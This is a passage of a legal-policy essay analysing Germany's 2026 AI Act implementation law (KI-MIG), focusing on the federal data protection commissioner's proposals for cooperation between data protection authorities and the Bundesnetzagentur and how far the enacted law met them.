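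She objected to the passage about data protection authorities' focus on fundamental rights and lack of experience with product regulation, calling it a problematic generalisation. She added that the government had overlooked that the AI Act takes the very high level of independence in data protection supervision as its benchmark for especially sensitive high-risk uses. She also rejected the idea that protecting fundamental rights conflicts with regulating AI. In her view, such protection is an integral part of trustworthy AI regulation, and the Act's uniform duties are meant both to protect rights and to support innovation.

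Her last point answers the government well. The government itself had listed a high level of protection for fundamental rights among the Act's aims, so a focus on those rights can hardly disqualify a supervisor. Her complaint about generalisation is less convincing on product regulation, because she gave no example of a data protection authority with experience in it. Her office's annual report for 2024 described experience mostly with how AI processes personal data.

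Her argument about independence is compatible with the wording of Article 74(8), because other authorities can also meet a benchmark. She did not repeat the state authorities' claim that EU law had already assigned them the task. She also did not say whether the chamber met the benchmark, although this was the weakest part of the government's plan. When describing the bill's structure, she noted without further comment that the Bundesnetzagentur was to supervise the Article 74(8) systems, "at least at the federal level".

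She did not ask the Bundestag in the statement to transfer these powers, or any others under the AI Act, to the data protection authorities. In September 2024 she had wanted them to supervise AI as a whole, citing their independence, their expertise and the low cost. By March 2026, independence was the only one of these arguments she still used to criticise the choice of authority, and she used it to correct the government's reasoning. Most of the statement was about how the Bundesnetzagentur and the data protection authorities should work together.

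## Her proposals for cooperation and the law passed in 2026

In her statement of 20 March 2026, Specht-Riemenschneider asked that the data protection authorities interpret the rule on sensitive data in bias tests, write binding guidelines for routine cases, have a say in difficult cases and stay free to run their own sandboxes. The KI-MIG of 22 July 2026 met none of these four requests in full. But much of what she wanted follows from EU law anyway, so the authorities missed out on a clear procedure more than on legal powers.

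### The Meta judgment

A market surveillance authority checking whether an AI system endangers fundamental rights will often come across personal data and then have to form a view on data protection law. In her statement for the BfDI, Specht-Riemenschneider relied on the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 4 July 2023 in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which dealt with the same problem in competition law.

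In 2019 the Federal Cartel Office prohibited Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, from combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites without the users' voluntary consent. The office treated the breach of the GDPR as part of an abuse of market power. Meta objected that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

The Court allowed the office to examine GDPR compliance where its own case required this, but the office may not depart from a decision that the competent data protection authority has already taken on the same or similar conduct. If that authority is still investigating or has not started, the office must consult it and find out whether to wait. The office may carry on if the authority raises no objection or does not reply within a reasonable time.

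Specht-Riemenschneider applied this duty to market surveillance authorities. That seems right, because the Court derived it from the general principle that public bodies in the EU must cooperate loyally. She went further, writing that the judgment makes the data protection authority's assessment decisive. This is true of a formal decision but less clear for an informal opinion. She also did not mention that the other authority may proceed if it gets no reply. In support of her reading, she cited Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who has an obvious interest in it.

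She concluded that the legislature should set clear rules for how authorities cooperate so that they do not contradict each other. The judgment does not require such a statute, since the duty to cooperate applies without one. The best argument for her proposals was that this general duty does not specify which of eighteen authorities an official in Bonn should ask, at what stage, or how long to wait for an answer.

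### What she asked for

Specht-Riemenschneider argued that Article 10(5), on sensitive data in bias tests, was a data protection rule inside a product law, so data protection authorities should have final authority to interpret it. She wanted the KI-MIG to state this, as the bill already did for Article 59, on personal data in sandboxes. She called the change declaratory, meaning it would only confirm existing EU law.

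The July 2026 amendments replaced Article 10(5) with the broader Article 4a. Her request remains relevant, because she had cited a joint opinion in which the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor claimed the same role under the planned successor. More organisations are also now entitled to use sensitive data, so disputes about what the rule permits are likely to become more common.

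Her main proposal concerned Articles 79 and 82. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that suspects that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the AI Act, the authority can have it corrected or withdrawn. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Both articles already require contact with the bodies that protect fundamental rights but leave the details open. The bill required the authorities concerned to tell each other what measures they planned, and market surveillance authorities to "involve" the data protection authorities where a case affected their responsibilities. It did not specify when to involve them or how much weight to give their view.

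She proposed a two-track procedure. For straightforward cases, the data protection authorities would write and update guidelines that market surveillance authorities would have to follow when assessing data protection questions. For complex cases that the guidelines did not fit, the market surveillance authority would have to obtain an assessment from the competent data protection authority and take account of it in the rest of the procedure. The data protection authorities would then use experience from the complex cases to update the guidelines.

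Her last request was that the bill leave intact the data protection authorities' power to run their own sandboxes focused on data protection, and she pointed to examples in France, Norway and the United Kingdom. She also welcomed the bill's requirement that the Bundesnetzagentur involve these authorities in its own sandbox.

Her office already had one, the ReguLab. The BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), her annual report for 2025, describes a programme lasting several months for companies, researchers and public bodies with an unsolved data protection problem. The participants and her office first agree on a plan with goals and a timetable. Her staff then assess the technical development legally as it proceeds. They publish their findings at the end, so she preferred projects whose results would help many others. The first round concentrated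 on health. Her statement called the ReguLab a success, but it was too early to judge because the programme had started only in early 2026.

### An invented example

A made-up case shows the difference the two-track procedure would have made. A company in Cologne sells a federal agency software that ranks job applicants. The company tests the software on health data from 4,000 past applicants to check whether it disadvantages people with chronic illnesses. A rejected applicant complains to the Bundesnetzagentur.

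Hiring software is outside the Article 74(8) group, so the ordinary Bundesnetzagentur would handle the complaint rather than the independent chamber. Two data protection authorities also have a stake in the case, because the authority of North Rhine-Westphalia supervises the company and the BfDI supervises the federal agency.

| Authority | Under the bill | Under her model |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | Evaluates the software and involves both data protection authorities, but largely decides when and how | Applies the guidelines to routine questions and must obtain an assessment on difficult ones |
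| North Rhine-Westphalia's authority | Checks under data protection law whether the company could use the health data | The same, and also supplies an assessment of the bias test if the case is complex |
| BfDI | Checks how the federal agency uses applicants' data | The same, and also supplies an assessment of that use if the case is complex |

Suppose the Bundesnetzagentur finds the test too small to be reliable and wants the company to repeat it with more records. The state authority, however, thinks synthetic data would have been enough, so the company should not have used the real records at all. The bill would require the two authorities to tell each other what they intended to do. If they still disagreed, the company could receive one order to test on more health data and another to delete what it had.

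Under her model, the guidelines might settle routine points, such as how soon the company must delete the records and how it must document that synthetic data would not work. Whether synthetic data would have worked for this software is probably a complex question, so the Bundesnetzagentur would have to ask the state authority before giving its order. The Bundesnetzagentur would remain in charge of the AI Act case, and the applicant would still deal with three authorities, but the company would be less likely to receive contradictory orders.

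### Problems with the model

Specht-Riemenschneider wrote that "the data protection authorities" would provide the guidelines, without explaining how eighteen of them would agree on a text. The obvious forum is the DSK, but its resolutions do not legally bind its members. The guidelines could therefore bind the Bundesnetzagentur while the Bavarian authority remained free to take a different view in its own cases. The Bundestag could have solved this by letting a majority of the DSK adopt the guidelines, but she did not ask for that. European guidelines might help more. According to her annual report, the European Data Protection Board was working with the European Commission on guidelines about how the AI Act and data protection law fit together.

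The chamber for Article 74(8) systems must not accept instructions or outside influence, so binding guidelines also fit awkwardly with its independence. A defender of the model could reasonably reply that a general interpretation of the law is different from an instruction in a particular case, and that the chamber has to follow the law anyway. But this reply holds only if the guidelines keep to data protection law. A guideline that in effect decided whether a police system could stay on the market would go too far.

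The wording for complex cases is weaker. To "take account" of an assessment normally means to consider it seriously, so the Bundesnetzagentur could depart from it for good reasons. Oddly, the data protection authorities would then bind the agency in simple cases but only advise it in difficult ones. The DSK had demanded in October 2025 that its members' decisions on data protection law bind the agency. The Meta judgment partly makes up for the weaker wording, since a data protection authority that wants to be sure of its influence can issue a formal decision instead of an assessment.

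She also left open who decides whether a case is complex. In practice the Bundesnetzagentur would decide, and it could avoid a consultation by treating a case as simple. She proposed no deadline for the assessments, although companies would have wanted one and the Court's "reasonable time" is vague. A few more sentences in the bill could have closed these gaps, and they are no reason to prefer the general duty to "involve" the authorities, which has the same gaps and others.

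### What the Bundestag enacted

Specht-Riemenschneider and Klaus Müller, the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, both appeared at the hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee. In its report of 10 June, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the committee recommended adding an evaluation clause, a register for certain high-risk systems and a committee of federal and state authorities to the bill. It recommended no changes to the provisions on data protection authorities.

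The Greens had taken up two of her requests in a motion. They copied her proposal for binding guidelines almost word for word and asked for a clear rule on Article 10(5). CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted the motion down. Their vote is weak evidence that they objected to her ideas, because the motion contained 21 demands, including a ban on AI-based biometric identification in public spaces. The motion was also only a resolution, so it would not have changed the bill by itself.

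According to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the final debate and vote took place on 11 June. The industry association Bitkom welcomed the law before the vote. In its *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Bitkom executive Susanne Dehmel called the law good news for companies because it settled who was responsible for what. The Bundesregierung published the law in the official gazette on 28 July, and it entered into force the next day.

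| Her request | KI-MIG | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities interpret Article 10(5) | No provision | No |
| Binding guidelines for simple cases | No provision | No |
| Compulsory involvement in complex cases | § 9(4): general duty to involve them, unchanged from the bill | Partly |
| Freedom to run their own sandboxes | § 13: no prohibition, but no express guarantee | Partly |

On Article 10(5), the legislature came close to accepting her premise. In another part of the same legislation, which amends the Social Code, it acknowledged that the AI Act may contain directly applicable rules on the protection of personal data, but it did not specify who interprets them. Because she had asked the legislature only to confirm that the data protection authorities have this role, they can still claim it, now under Article 4a. If the Bundesnetzagentur disagrees, a court may have to decide.

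The KI-MIG keeps the bill's duty to share information about planned measures (§ 9(2)). It also lets the authorities exchange personal data and trade secrets if strictly necessary (§ 9(5)). The bill already contained this provision when she called for more precise rules. In the invented example, the state authority would learn of the planned order for a bigger test, but the Bundesnetzagentur would not have to wait for the state authority's assessment.

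For cybersecurity, the Bundestag did create something similar to her guidelines. Under § 10, the Bundesnetzagentur and the cybersecurity authority, currently the Federal Office for Information Security, must jointly draw up requirements for checking how well high-risk systems are protected against attacks. So lawmakers thought it practical for a specialist authority to help set the standards AI inspectors use. The cybersecurity rule is easier to apply because it involves one specialist authority instead of eighteen, but that does not explain why data protection got no comparable rule. Her statement did not mention § 10, although it would have been a useful precedent.

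Her request on sandboxes was a little more successful. Under § 13(2), the Bundesnetzagentur must involve the competent data protection authority in its own sandbox, and that authority assesses compliance with Article 59. The supervisory powers of other authorities do not change. Section 13(1) expressly protects sandboxes run by other "competent national authorities", but the AI Act uses this term for market surveillance and notifying authorities, and the BfDI is neither. The ReguLab can therefore continue under data protection law, but it cannot offer everything an official AI sandbox does. For example, Article 59's permission to reuse personal data applies only in official sandboxes.

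A state data protection authority could have a larger role than the BfDI if its state names it as the market surveillance authority for the state's own public bodies. It could then run an official sandbox and would belong to the new federal-state committee on AI, which is for market surveillance authorities. The Act does not expressly give the BfDI a seat on that committee.

The law kept the independent chamber unchanged, with the agency's president and vice-presidents as its members. The Greens wanted to put the chamber in an independent body modelled on the one for the Digital Services Act. The Left argued that the overlap between the chamber and the agency's leadership probably violated the AI Act's independence requirement, and abstained on the bill. The chamber must submit its first annual report to the Bundestag by 31 March 2027.

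The new evaluation clause, § 19, gives the data protection authorities another chance to influence the supervisory structure. The government must review that structure within 18 months and again within three years, and must involve the authorities both times. The first review is due by the end of January 2028, less than two months after the duties for most sensitive high-risk uses begin. There will be hardly any experience with cases like the hiring software by then, so the second review, due by July 2029, should be more informative.

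### The powers that data protection authorities keep

In her annual report, Specht-Riemenschneider stressed that the bill did not affect the existing responsibilities of the data protection authorities. In the invented example, the state authority could still question the Cologne company, inspect its records and order it to delete the health data, all without the Bundesnetzagentur's permission.

She also pointed to new powers under Article 77. If the documents that a data protection authority obtains under this article do not show whether a high-risk system violates fundamental rights, the authority can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The BfDI might ask for a test in which the hiring software ranks pairs of applications that are identical except that one shows a long absence through illness. If the software consistently ranked the applications with the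 absence lower, the BfDI would have evidence that it could hardly obtain from the federal agency's files.

This is a gain for data protection authorities, because the GDPR was not designed for testing products. But the Bundesnetzagentur would organise the test, so the BfDI would depend on its staff and technical skill. Most of the documentation is also not required until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

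The Bundesnetzagentur has less power over public bodies than over companies. Under § 17(2) of the KI-MIG, authorities cannot fine public bodies for breaking the AI Act. If the Bundesnetzagentur finds that a federal agency has broken the Act, § 9(3) generally requires the Bundesnetzagentur to inform the agency's superior authority and let that authority comment before it takes action. The BfDI's own powers therefore matter more with a federal agency than they would with a private employer.

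### Staff and succession

The cooperation will also depend on whether the authorities have enough staff. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) estimated 43 posts for the Bundesnetzagentur, including 9.8 for administration. The other 33.2 were for inspections and the agency's other new tasks, including the work of the chamber. The Greens asked for enough posts and for the agency to fill them promptly in the motion that the committee rejected.

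The government estimated costs of roughly €1 million a year for the BfDI, including €596,000 for direct staff costs. That would pay for about five people at the cost per specialist post that the government assumed for the Bundesnetzagentur. The BfDI says it received over 5,300 complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023. Five more people could help write guidelines and answer some difficult questions, but they could not review every AI system that processes personal data. This supports Specht-Riemenschneider's idea of settling routine questions in advance and shows why a consultation procedure without deadlines could have become slow.

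Her successor, Moritz Hennemann, supports moving data protection supervision of businesses to the BfDI if his office grows accordingly. In the invented example, the Bundesnetzagentur would then have one data protection authority to consult about both the company and the federal agency.
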